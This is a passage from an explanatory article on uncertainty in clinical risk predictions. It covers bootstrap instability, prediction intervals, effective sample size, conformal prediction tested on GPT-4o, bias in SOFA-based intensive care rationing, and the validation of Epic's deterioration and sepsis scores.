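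The multiverse paper applies the procedure to 40,830 people who had heart attacks, 2,851 of whom (7%) died within 30 days. The model used eight facts about each patient, such as age and blood pressure. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the bootstrap models gave estimates between 15% and 25%, so the prediction was fairly stable. When the researchers rebuilt the model on just 500 of these people, 35 of whom had died, the range for a patient with the same predicted risk widened to about 0 to 80%. The model built on 500 people had a slightly higher AUC on its own data (0.82, against 0.80 for the original), so someone who compared only the AUCs would have picked the less stable model.

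More complex methods have the same problem. Riley and Collins tried a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, on 752 of the heart attack patients. With the software's default settings, the bootstrap models gave predictions ranging from 0 to 50% for a patient whose original prediction was 10%. Restricting the depth of the trees made the forest about as stable as an ordinary regression. But when they held back 300 of the 752 patients to recalibrate it, the average gap between the original and bootstrap predictions rose from 1.9 to 4.5 percentage points. A small hospital may not have enough data both to build a model and to recalibrate it.

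Averaging many models reduces instability but doesn't remove it, and the average is harder to explain than a single formula. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes building the bootstrap into the training of one model, to make its predictions more stable while still letting doctors see how it calculates them.

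Instability is usually worst for the kinds of patients who are rare in the data. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, calculated how precise a model of acute kidney injury would be if researchers built it on 795 patients, well above the usual minimum of 511 for such a model. The expected 95% intervals averaged 13 percentage points wide for White patients, 24 for Black patients and 35 for Asian patients, a difference that a single figure on a screen would not show.

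### Three patients with intervals

The 2025 paper by Riley and colleagues gives examples of what an interval can add. For the imaginary 54-year-old with a head injury, CRASH reports a 59% risk with an interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. That interval is useful to a doctor because every value in it is a high risk. IMPACT, another tool for head injuries, reports no interval.

The paper also compares two models of death after a heart attack, one built on all 40,830 patients and one on 500. The model built on 500 patients estimated one patient's risk of death at 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. A risk of 8% would be close to the average for heart attack patients, while a risk of 58% would make death more likely than survival. Riley and colleagues conclude that this model could not guide decisions for some patients.

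In the third example, a man has decided to have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5%. The model's formula gives 5.1%, so he should have one, but the average of his bootstrap predictions is 4.7%, which is below his threshold. Riley and colleagues prefer the average because the formula doesn't account for the other models that the data could have produced.

Ignoring uncertainty can therefore reverse a decision, but here the wrong choice does little harm on average. A 5% threshold implies that the benefit of finding a cancer is 19 times the harm of a needless biopsy. Measured in needless biopsies, a biopsy at a risk of 4.7% has an expected harm of 0.953 and an expected benefit of 0.047 × 19, or 0.893. If the man has the biopsy anyway, the expected net harm is 0.06 of a needless biopsy. Near a threshold, the two choices are almost equally good by definition, so small errors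 there do little harm.

### What the intervals leave out

These intervals measure how much an estimate would change if the same researchers applied the same method to another sample from the same population. They assume that the form of the model is right, that the measurements are sound and that the new patient comes from the population in the records. If any of these assumptions fails, the interval does not widen.

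Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, tried to measure how much a patient's estimated risk depends on modelling choices that commonly differ between researchers. They predicted the risk of cancer for 100 women with ovarian tumours in Leuven, Belgium. They used 33 variations of the modelling method, 6 ways of defining tumour size or filling in missing results, and training patients from 3 hospitals (Leuven, Rome or Malmö), which makes 594 combinations. They built a model for each combination on each of 100 random samples, for a total of 59,400 models, and then repeated the exercise with larger samples.

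| Patients used to build each model | Average 95% range for one woman, sampling alone | Average 95% range, all sources |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points |

With 10,000 patients, a standard interval would have been about 4 points wide, while predictions from the full set of models differed by an average of 39 points. For one woman, the predictions covered almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. At the 10% threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of the models led to a different decision from the majority, compared with 1% when only the sample varied. The average AUC was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row of the table.

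The 39 points are partly due to badly calibrated models among the 59,400, which a careful hospital would have rejected. Cancer was also common in this group (37%), which leaves more room for predictions to differ than a rare outcome would. But every model used the same six facts about each woman. Models that used different facts, as APACHE II and MPM II did, would probably have produced a wider range. The exact figure matters less than the trend down the columns, where using 25 times as many patients removed most of the disagreement due to sampling but little of the disagreement from other sources.

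Testing a model on new patients can reveal some of the hidden error. Riley and colleagues show a calibration curve, with an interval around it, for a model of breast cancer recurrence. Among women with a stated risk of 20%, the actual risk was between 25% and 45%. A hospital could give patients this range instead of the original number. But the range describes everyone with the same stated risk, whatever their age or type of tumour, so it is less specific to each patient than an interval from the original data.

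### How many similar patients there were

An interval is not the only way to express how much evidence there is for a number. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, propose converting a prediction's uncertainty into a count of patients. If we watched n patients exactly like this one and a share p of them died, the variance of that death rate would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting this equal to the variance of the model's prediction and solving for n gives the effective sample size:

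effective sample size = p(1 − p) / variance of the prediction

For the CRASH patient, p is 0.59, and an interval about 22 points wide implies a standard error of roughly 0.055. The effective sample size is 0.242/0.003, or about 80, so the prediction is as precise as a rate measured in that many people with the same characteristics. The same calculation for the heart attack patient with a 24% risk gives an effective sample size of about 11.

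Thomassen and colleagues illustrate effective sample size with 1,214 heart attack patients, only 28 of whom arrived in shock. A doctor could truthfully tell a patient in shock that the prediction came from a study of 1,214 people, but saying that effectively only about 28 of them were like this patient would be more informative. Even in a data set of 23,034 patients, a model with 15 predictors had an effective sample size below 30 for 16 people.

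Leaving shock out of the model sharply raises the effective sample size for patients in shock, because they then count as similar to everyone else of their age. But shock is a strong predictor of death, so the new estimate would precisely describe patients of that age in general, not patients in shock. For this reason, Thomassen and colleagues doubt that effective sample sizes can be compared between models. The measure also behaves oddly in the common type of model for yes-or-no outcomes when a predicted risk is close to 0 or 100%. For some young patients at very low risk, the effective sample size was larger than the number of patients in the whole study.

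Patients can picture "about 28 people like you" more easily than a standard error. But this figure leaves out the same sources of error as the interval, because it assumes that the model is correct. It may be most useful as a warning. Barreñada and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, that a tool could decline to give a prediction when the effective sample size is below 10.

### Conformal prediction

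Another approach, conformal prediction, replaces a single answer with a set of answers designed to include the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any model, including one whose workings nobody can inspect. In *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues recommend it for medical AI.

Suppose a model gives each patient a probability of dying and a probability of surviving. Researchers take 99 past patients whose outcomes are known and whose data were not used to train the model. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The researchers sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. When a new patient arrives, they score both possible outcomes in the same way and keep every outcome whose score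 is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85 and the model gives a 70% chance of death, death scores 0.30 and survival scores 0.70, so the set contains both. If the model gives a 95% chance of death, survival scores 0.95, which is above the cut-off, so the set contains only death.

The guarantee requires the new patient to come from the same population as the 99. The score for the patient's true outcome is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. Ninety of those places are at or below the cut-off, so the set contains the true outcome 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, but many of its sets will contain both outcomes, which makes them always correct but uninformative to the doctor.

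Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, tried the method on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They gave it notes from the first 24 hours in intensive care for patients with acute kidney failure and asked for one word, "yes" if the patient was at risk of dying in hospital and "no" otherwise. They asked 30 times per patient and used the probabilities the model assigned to each word. Of 4,714 admissions, 910 (19.3%) ended in death, but the researchers removed most of the survivors to make the two outcomes equally common. They used half of the remaining 1,354 records to set the cut-off and the other half to test it.

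The sets contained the true outcome for 90.4% of the test patients, just above the 90% target. But the rate was 99.7% for patients who died and 81.1% for those who survived. The guarantee applies only to the average over all patients, so coverage above the target for one outcome can offset coverage below it for the other. Of the sets, 67.1% contained both outcomes.

The balanced test also makes the results look better than they would in practice. Before the conformal step, GPT-4o answered "yes" for 93% of the patients who died, but it answered "no" for only 13% of the survivors. Among those to whom it answered "yes", 52% died, a figure known as the precision. With the original death rate, 1,000 patients would include 193 who die and 807 who survive:

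| | Die | Survive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o answers "yes" | 179 | 702 | 881 |
| GPT-4o answers "no" | 14 | 105 | 119 |
| All | 193 | 807 | 1,000 |

Precision falls to 179/881, or about 20%. Since 19.3% of all the patients die, a doctor learns almost nothing from a "yes". Overall coverage would also fall, to about 85% (0.193 × 99.7% + 0.807 × 81.1%), because survivors would make up most of the patients. The cut-off came from a population in which half the patients died, so the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to a real ward.

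Sets with only one outcome are not the most trustworthy, though they should be. No set was empty, so a survivor's set was wrong only if it contained death alone. That happened to 18.9% of survivors, while just 1.2% had a set containing survival alone. Among the patients who died, about 45.5% had a set containing death alone. At the real death rate, a set containing death alone would be right for 88 patients in every 1,000 and wrong for about 153, so a family told that the method had ruled out survival would be misinformed more often than not.

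The question was partly at fault, because almost anyone in intensive care with kidney failure is "at risk" of dying. "Yes" was therefore often a reasonable answer, even for patients who survived. This makes the results weaker evidence about how well language models can estimate a patient's chances than about the conformal method, which met its target overall but not for survivors.

Setting a separate cut-off for each outcome would help, because it guarantees 90% coverage both among patients who die and among those who survive. Both guarantees hold even if the death rate changes, as long as the patients within each group stay similar. But it leaves fewer past patients for setting each cut-off. In this study, separate cut-offs would probably have put survival back into many of the survivors' sets, but they would also have produced even more sets with both outcomes.

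For a patient whose true risk is 30%, a 90% set has to contain both outcomes most of the time, even if the model is perfect. The set is then the same for a 30% risk as for a 60% risk, a difference that may matter a great deal to a family. Sets are more useful for sorting cases than for describing a prognosis. *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) used a related method to sort head scans into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups, with guaranteed accuracy for the first two. Leaving 14% of scans in the uncertain group cut false alarms from 233 to 8. On a second dataset, which a senior specialist had carefully labelled, accuracy for the low-risk group fell below the guaranteed level. The routine reports used to set the cut-offs had probably missed some abnormalities, and a statistical guarantee can't correct for wrong labels.

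### Should a tool show intervals at all?

In their 2021 textbook *Medical Risk Prediction Models*, Gerds and Kattan consider intervals around a predicted risk to be of limited use, mainly because they are hard to interpret, though they note that many clinicians and statisticians "adamantly demand" them. A percentage already expresses uncertainty about what will happen. A range adds uncertainty about the percentage itself, and patients can easily misread 48% to 69% as a range of possible outcomes. Thomassen and colleagues also cite an earlier article by Kattan for the concern that intervals make patients more worried.

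Decision theory partly supports the sceptics. The expected benefit of treating a patient depends only on the average risk. If the threshold for treatment is 10%, a clinician should treat two patients who each have an average risk of 12%, even if one has an interval of 11% to 13% and the other 2% to 40%. A clinician who has to act now, without learning more, can ignore the interval as long as the average accounts for the uncertainty.

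Often, however, it is possible to learn more. A better estimate would be very unlikely to change the decision for the patient with the narrow interval. It might change the decision for the other patient, so it makes sense to order another test, ask a specialist or consult a model built on more patients like them. Riley and colleagues give the example of a prostate cancer risk of 0.5% with an interval of 0.1% to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might be content with that estimate, while a healthy man of 40 might want more information before he decides against a biopsy. The interval also matters to a hospital choosing between two tools, because one as wide as 8% to 58% is a good reason not to buy the model that produced it.

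A serious objection to showing an interval is that it can itself create false precision. If a screen shows 28% to 32% but equally good models give estimates from 10% to 50%, the narrow interval will reassure people who would have been more careful with 30% alone. Leaving out the interval doesn't fix this, because a single number can also seem too precise, and it shows no uncertainty at all. Developers should calculate intervals for every model and describe them as the minimum uncertainty. Whether to show one to a particular patient depends on what the patient wants to know and whether the range could change a decision.

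### Decimals and rounding

Even a tool that shows no interval makes a claim about precision through the number of digits it prints. Rounding to the nearest 10 points suggests that "30%" means something between 25% and 35%, while "30.0%" suggests a value between 29.95% and 30.05%. The formula for effective sample size shows how many similar patients it would take for a 95% interval to fit inside each of these ranges:

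| Printed as | Range implied | Similar patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, to the nearest 10 points | 25% to 35% | about 320 |
| 30%, to the nearest 5 points | 27.5% to 32.5% | about 1,300 |
| 30%, to the nearest point | 29.5% to 30.5% | about 32,000 |
| 30.0% | 29.95% to 30.05% | about 3.2 million |

These are minimums because they allow only for sampling error. The CRASH estimate has an effective sample size of about 80, so even rounding to the nearest 10 points slightly overstates its precision. It would be fair to say "about 60%, and probably between 50% and 70%". Giving a mid-range risk for one patient to a decimal place is almost never justified.

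For small risks, rounding to one significant figure, as in "about 4 in 1,000", works better than rounding to the nearest percentage point. Rounding 0.4% to the nearest point gives 0%, which a patient would take to mean that there was no danger. The difference between 0.4% and 1.4% can also matter.

Software should still keep the unrounded numbers for calculations and round them only when displaying them to a person. If 1,000 patients each have a 0.4% risk of death, a hospital should expect four deaths, but adding up risks rounded to the nearest percent would give zero.

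Rounding does not make an estimate reliable when it is based on almost no evidence. For the heart attack patient with an interval of 8% to 58%, reporting "about 20%" is hardly more honest than reporting 24%. The tool should show the whole range, or a message that its data include too few similar patients to give a figure.

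## Illness scores used to ration intensive care

Uncertainty in a risk estimate matters most when hospitals use the estimate to decide who gets the last bed. Most crisis standards of care that American states and hospitals published before and during the COVID-19 pandemic called for ranking patients by SOFA score.

### How SOFA is calculated

Staff take the worst value of each measurement in the past 24 hours and give each organ system 0 to 4 points. These are the original rules, slightly simplified:

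| Organ system | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs (blood oxygen pressure ÷ share of oxygen breathed in) | above 400 | 400 or less | 300 or less | 200 or less, with breathing support | 100 or less, with breathing support |
| Circulation | normal | mean blood pressure below 70 | low-dose drug support | medium dose | high dose |
| Brain (Glasgow Coma Scale, where 15 is fully alert) | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | below 6 |
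| Kidneys (creatinine, mg/dL) | below 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9 | above 5.0 |
| Liver (bilirubin, mg/dL) | below 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | above 12.0 |
| Clotting (platelets, thousands per mm³) | above 150 | 150 or less | 100 or less | 50 or less | 20 or less |

A woman with pneumonia is breathing through a ventilator mask. Her oxygen ratio is 180 (3 points), her mean blood pressure is 65 without drugs to raise it (1 point) and her creatinine is 1.9 (1 point). Everything else is normal, so her total is 5. If nobody had measured her bilirubin, it would count as normal under the usual rule.

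Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* that the European specialists who devised SOFA in 1994 meant it only to describe organ failure, so they wrote no equation for predicting death. They did expect a link with death, but *Validity of the total SOFA score in patients ≥ 80 years old* notes that they advised against using the total as a measure of overall severity. Adding up the points works only if failure of each organ is equally dangerous and the steps from 0 to 4 reflect how badly each organ is failing.

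### From points to priority tiers

Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, describe three widely imitated systems. Each drops the rule of first come, first served and sends scarce treatment to the patients with the fewest points:

| System | First priority | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0–5 | 6–8 | 9–11 | 12 or more |
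| New York | 0–7 | 8–11 | 12 or more | none |
| Maryland | 0–8 | 9–11 | 12–14 | 15 or more |

Intensive care would go to only the first tier in a severe shortage and to all but the last tier in a mild one. The Pennsylvania and Maryland systems also lower the priority of some patients with serious chronic illness. A patient with 8 points is in the first tier in Maryland and the second in the other two states.

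Suppose the woman with pneumonia and a second woman both need the last bed, and their results are identical except that the second woman's creatinine is 2.0 instead of 1.9. The second woman has 6 points instead of 5, so under the Pennsylvania cut-offs the first woman gets the bed. In the databases that Ranzani and colleagues pooled, 6.6% of patients with 5 points died in intensive care, compared with 7.8% of those with 6. At those rates, if both women were treated in 100 such pairs, both would survive in about 86 pairs, only the woman with 5 points in about 7, and only the woman with 6 points in about 6. If the patient without the bed always dies, a hospital would have to make this choice about 170 times for the rule to save one more life than tossing a coin.

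The boundaries in the three systems differ in how much evidence lies behind them:

| Line for first priority | Deaths just below it | Deaths just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania (5 or 6 points) | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| New York (7 or 8 points) | 11.6% | 16.2% |
| Maryland (8 or 9 points) | 16.2% | 16.9% |

The difference at Maryland's cutoff could be due to chance, even though the comparison includes nearly 29,000 patients. Pennsylvania's second tier, by contrast, includes both patients with 6 points and patients with 8, although their death rates were 7.8% and 16.2%.

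A one-point difference can also come from scoring errors. Lambden, Laterre and colleagues (2019), in *The SOFA score*, report that the brain component has the most errors, partly because staff have to guess how alert a sedated patient would be without the drugs. Roy, Showstark and colleagues (2021), in *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, report that five doctors at the Yale New Haven hospitals checked an automatic SOFA calculator against their own scoring of 50 patients. The typical disagreement was zero, but about a quarter of the scores differed by a point or more. A plan could allow for this by treating patients within a point or two of each other as tied and drawing lots.

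### Black patients and the kidney component

Miller and colleagues applied the three systems to 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black and White patients had the same median score, 4, and similar shares of each group fell into each tier. Their death rates within the tiers were different. These are the figures for the Pennsylvania system:

| Tier | Black patients who died | White patients who died |
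|---|---|---|
| First (0–5 points) | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Second (6–8) | 10.9% | 12.4% |
| Third (9–11) | 26.2% | 23.8% |
| Fourth (12 or more) | 47.7% | 50.1% |

The difference is reversed in the third tier, though that could be due to chance. When the researchers compared patients within the same hospital, Black patients had 35% lower odds of death in the first tier and 22% lower odds in the last. The overall pattern held when they left out patients with limits on their treatment.

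The kidney component is the most likely source of much of this gap. It was the only one of the six components on which Black patients died less often than White patients with the same points, and on the clotting component they died more often. Creatinine tends to be higher in Black patients than in White patients with the same kidney function, and 20% of the Black patients had a history of kidney disease, compared with 12% of the White patients. *Describing organ dysfunction in the intensive care unit* points out that SOFA does not distinguish long-standing organ dysfunction from new. Someone who has lived for years with a creatinine of 3.5 therefore arrives with 3 points before the new illness adds any.

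To estimate how many Black patients SOFA would wrongly give lower priority, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-offs for Black patients by two points, so that those who qualified for treatment had the same adjusted odds of death as the White patients who qualified. In a severe shortage under the Pennsylvania system, 2,601 more Black patients would qualify, or 15.6% of all the Black patients in the study and nearly half of those the plan would have excluded. The figure was 1,501 for New York's cut-offs and 1,086 for Maryland's. In a mild shortage under the Pennsylvania system, the figure was 379, more than half of the 669 Black patients in the last tier.

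These counts depend on a standard of fairness that compares the average risk of everyone admitted. The 2,601 patients had 6 or 7 points. The study's tier counts imply that 9.4% of them died, compared with 11.1% of White patients with the same points, so SOFA did overstate their risk. But in the data from Ranzani and colleagues, each point between 5 and 7 adds about 2.5 percentage points of risk, so the overstatement amounts to less than one SOFA point, not two. Under a standard that compared individual patients at the cutoff, fewer would probably count as wrongly excluded.

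Two overlapping studies of COVID-19 patients at Yale found a different pattern, with Black patients more likely than White patients to have high scores. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* (Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues, 2021) found that Black patients had about 1.5 times the odds of White patients of scoring 6 or more. Roy and colleagues found such scores in 19% of Black and 13% of White patients, yet 11% of the Black patients died in hospital, compared with 15% of the White patients. The White patients were much older, with a median age of 75 against 62. After adjustment for age, SOFA and several other factors, the two groups had similar odds of death. Age may therefore explain part of the apparent racial error in the scores. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the gap in the larger study by Miller and colleagues remained after adjustment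 for age, chronic illness and diagnosis.

### What SOFA misses by ignoring age

In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (2025), Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues studied 7,660 adults on life support at 22 hospitals around Chicago and St. Louis between March 2020 and March 2022. They chose the sample so that 90% had COVID-19, as in a severe surge. They fitted their models to the Chicago patients and tested them on the St. Louis patients, after adjusting for the lower death rate there.

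SOFA predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but only 5% did. Among patients over 80, 31% died, compared with a predicted 14%. The younger patients had higher SOFA scores on average (6.3 against 5.3), so a plan based on SOFA would tend to give priority to the older patients, despite their higher death rate.

The researchers then built a score that includes age:

score = SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18)

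Each decade of age counts as much as 2.6 SOFA points. Under the Pennsylvania cut-offs, a 70-year-old with 5 points is in the first tier, ahead of a 40-year-old with 9 points in the third. With age included, the 40-year-old goes first because their score is lower, at 14.7 compared with 18.5.

Adding age to SOFA corrected most of the error across age groups but much less of the error across racial groups. In St. Louis, 12.0% of Black patients' episodes of life support ended in death or a move to hospice; SOFA alone predicted 13.6%, and SOFA with age predicted 13.4%.

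The new score still ranked patients poorly. In St. Louis its AUC was 0.62, compared with 0.54 for SOFA alone and 0.51 for New York's three tiers, which is hardly better than guessing. SOFA does better across whole intensive care units because many patients there are only mildly ill. Ranzani and colleagues found an AUC of 0.77 for the original version in that setting. Rationing means choosing among patients who all need life support, and SOFA ranks them much less accurately.

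We can convert these AUCs into lives saved by picturing 100 random pairs of the St. Louis patients, with one intensive care place for each pair. About 14% of episodes ended in death or hospice, so in about 24 pairs exactly one patient would survive with treatment. A coin toss would pick that patient 12 times, SOFA about 13 times and SOFA with age about 15 times. If the patient who misses out always dies, adding age would save about two more lives per 100 choices than using SOFA alone.

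### The dispute over adding age

Hermsen and colleagues argue that saving two extra lives in 100 choices is worthwhile, since the stated goal of most plans is to save the most lives. Leaving age out also harms younger patients who lose a bed to someone less likely to survive. American authorities already took age into account when they allocated COVID-19 vaccines and antiviral drugs.

In 2020, the federal health department's Office for Civil Rights issued guidance that hospitals should not deny care because of stereotypes, judgments about quality of life or a person's relative "worth" based on age or disability. Many states removed age from their plans or gave it less weight after that. Hermsen and colleagues, who include a law professor, reply that the guidance isn't binding and that no court has tested it. They also point out that the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 allows more use of age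 than the corresponding laws allow for race, sex or disability. They read the Act as allowing a program to use age to approximate something it needs to measure but practically can't, such as a patient's chance of surviving. This is one side's legal argument, and a state that fears a lawsuit has reason to be more careful about using age.

The moral objection is about equal treatment. Tolchin and colleagues report that some countries restricted intensive care for elderly people early in the pandemic, but critics quickly forced them to change course. American planners also widely rejected the goal of saving the most years of life, because it would count against older people, disabled people and racial groups with shorter life expectancy. Hermsen and colleagues' score uses age only to predict who will survive the present illness, so an 80-year-old with a good chance of survival would not lose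 priority for having fewer years left.

In practice, though, their score would rank patients mostly by age. Half of the SOFA scores in St. Louis lay between 4 and 7, and an age difference of less than 12 years outweighs that three-point spread. As with the COVID-19 models, the weight given to age may also partly reflect past decisions to limit treatment, especially since the study counted a move to hospice as a death. If so, a plan that used those records to refuse treatment would deny it to some patients partly because earlier patients had chosen to limit theirs.

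Any risk of death that a doctor gives a family should take age into account, because an estimate without it can be wrong by a factor of two or more. A state may still leave age out when it ranks patients for intensive care, for the sake of equal treatment, as long as it admits that this could lead to more deaths. It shouldn't say that the remaining SOFA tiers rank patients by chance of survival, because they barely do so among patients on life support.

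Race is simpler in one respect, because hardly anyone wants it in the formula. Hermsen and colleagues reject adding it because the score would then openly prioritize patients by race, and they would prefer to fix the kidney component. Miller and colleagues also discuss reserving some beds for people from disadvantaged areas. That could offset unequal need for intensive care, but it would not correct the errors in the risk estimates.

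### Other scores and the new SOFA

Replacing SOFA with a score designed for prediction would help only partly. Tolchin and colleagues cite evidence that APACHE II, and even age alone, predicted deaths from severe COVID-19 lung failure better than SOFA. But *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* (Bradley, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study of 166,751 intensive care patients in which SOFA, APACHE IVa and a third score all predicted too many deaths among Black and Hispanic patients. APACHE includes age, so adding age isn't enough to remove the racial error.

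Scores for a single disease may do better. Bradley and colleagues tested seven pneumonia scores on patients at eight hospitals in Louisville, Kentucky. Six ranked Black and White patients equally well by risk of death, and the seventh did better for Black patients (an AUC of 0.87, against 0.81 for White patients). But equal ranking doesn't guarantee equal calibration. Among patients the REA-ICU index classed as severe, 8.4% of Black patients and 11.4% of White patients died. For the other six scores, the difference in deaths among severe cases could have been due to chance.

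The 2025 revision of SOFA has no points for age, so it cannot correct that error directly. It does now give patients on renal replacement therapy, such as dialysis, the maximum 4 points for kidney function, according to *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*. This makes scoring more consistent between hospitals, but chronic kidney disease can still put a patient in a lower tier. SOFA might predict outcomes about as well without creatinine. *Admission creatinine and outcomes in very elderly critically ill patients*, a 2026 study, found that the original SOFA had an AUC of 0.79 both with and without it, though that may not hold for younger patients.

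*Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, an early test of the new version on a Boston hospital's records, found similar calibration across the recorded racial and ethnic groups, though the score predicted somewhat too many deaths for Hispanic patients. But this comparison leaves out many of the sickest patients, because the hospital had no record of race for 14% of patients, and they died at twice the average rate. Their odds of death were nearly double what the score implied.

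States that adopt the new version will also need new cut-offs. When Ranzani and colleagues rescored American patients, 40% of the patients' scores fell, typically by 3 points, and 11% rose, typically by 2. If states kept the old tier boundaries, many patients would change priority without any change in their condition.

### Simulated rationing

All these studies apply rationing rules on paper to patients whom hospitals actually treated. None of the 22 hospitals in the study by Hermsen and colleagues activated its crisis plan or ran out of ventilators, and Yale approved its plan but never used it. Miller and colleagues used records from years before the pandemic. Only 36% of their patients were on a ventilator, so many of the 2,601 Black patients in their largest estimate might never have competed for one.

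The records also show only how often patients with a given score died with intensive care, not how often they would have died without it. The benefit of a bed is the difference between those two rates. Someone with 2 points might recover on an ordinary ward, in which case giving them the last bed saves nobody, however good their chances look. The plans rank only patients who already need intensive care, which is meant to avoid this problem, but some of those patients need it more than others.

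Rationing intensive care by score would distort the evidence on how well the score predicts death. If a hospital refused intensive care to everyone who scored 12 or more, most of them would probably die, and its records would seem to confirm that patients with such scores die. Researchers could separate the effect of the illness from the effect of the refusal only if some patients with high scores still got a bed, for example through a lottery among patients with nearly equal scores.

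## Hospital prediction systems in use

Hospitals have rarely used scores to ration intensive care, but hundreds run programs that score their patients day and night. Many of these programs come from Epic Systems, whose electronic records hold about 41% of the American inpatient market, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Epic's Deterioration Index warns that a patient on an ordinary ward may be getting worse, and its sepsis model checks for organ failure caused by infection. Both score patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

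### Five million predictions in Minnesota

In early 2021, eight hospitals in the University of Minnesota's health system ran the Deterioration Index without showing staff the scores. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (2023), Byrd, Southwell and colleagues compared more than 5 million of these scores, from 13,737 patients, with the patients' outcomes. They defined deterioration as going on a ventilator, moving to intensive care or dying, and it occurred in 10.3% of hospital stays.

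The index had an AUC of 0.759 per observation but only 0.685 per hospital stay. The per-observation figure measures how well each score predicted deterioration within 12 hours. The per-stay figure measures how well the highest score of each stay predicted deterioration at any time afterwards. A ten-day stay produces nearly 1,000 scores, so a long, uneventful stay offers many chances for a high score, and the per-stay test counts only the highest.

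Per-stay testing can give a higher AUC than per-observation testing. Epic switched from per-stay to per-observation testing in 2022, and the average AUC it reports fell from 0.801 to 0.710. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference for the newer version of Epic's sepsis model, with an AUC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction across 31,951 hospital visits near Boston.

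The researchers' per-patient test followed common practice but was biased in the model's favour. For patients who developed sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole visit. It therefore ignored earlier false alarms in patients who later had sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave within hours, which left little time for false alarms. At the alert threshold Epic suggested, there were 6 false alerts for each true one when counted per patient, but 24 when counted per prediction. When the researchers simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms muted later, useful ones.

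Byrd and colleagues also looked for a good threshold for the Deterioration Index:

| Threshold | Scores in the 12 hours before a deterioration that reached it | Scores at or above it that a deterioration followed within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 37.4 | 50% | 2.1% |
| 63.9 | 11% | 8.2% |
| 68.3 | 8% | 10.0% |

Deterioration followed only 0.7% of all scores, so even a rate of 2.1% is three times the average and shows that the index does find patients at higher risk. But staff who respond at a score of 37.4 would check about 48 scores for each true warning, and they would miss most true warnings if they waited for a score of 68.3.

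Staff would have learned little from some of the true warnings. Reviewers read the charts of 50 patients who deteriorated and found no clearly preventable case, mostly because staff already knew the patients were critically ill or had moved them to intensive care for closer monitoring. The index also predicted the need for a ventilator much better three hours ahead (AUC 0.85) than three days ahead (0.68), but three hours ahead a nurse may well have noticed the problem too.

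### How an index comes to be read as a percentage

The index is a number between 0 and 100, so it looks like a percentage, especially beside an oxygen saturation, which is one. Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital group, tells its staff that the index appears as a colour-coded number on nurses' summary screens and can appear on display boards. At the New Jersey group RWJBarnabas Health, according to Becker's Hospital Review, scores up to 30 are green, 31 to 59 yellow, and 60 or more red. A score of 70 is therefore shown in red, with no indication that it does not mean a 70% risk.

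In Minnesota, the risk at that level was about 10% over the next 12 hours. The index's designers also trained it to predict emergency calls for a rapid response team, which the Minnesota records did not reliably include. Counting those calls would raise the risk above 10%, but probably not close to 70%.

A percentage risk also needs a defined event and time limit. The Deterioration Index models two outcomes on one scale, escalation of care within 12 hours and death within 38 hours, so a score of 60 is not the probability of either. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) states that a score of 60 from the sepsis model did not mean a 60% risk.

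Dutta and colleagues tested that model silently on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. They report an ECE of 0.05, which means that scores, read as percentages, were wrong by an average of 5 points. Only 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis, so the average error was larger than the average risk.

A hospital could convert scores into risks by counting outcomes among patients with each score, as researchers have done for SOFA, but the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups of patients. Patel and colleagues collected two studies that compared Epic's End-of-Life Care Index with deaths within a year. Of people with scores of 45 or more, 22% died in a study of older adults in the south-eastern United States and 38% died in a study of patients with metastatic cancer.

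### The sepsis model and its successor

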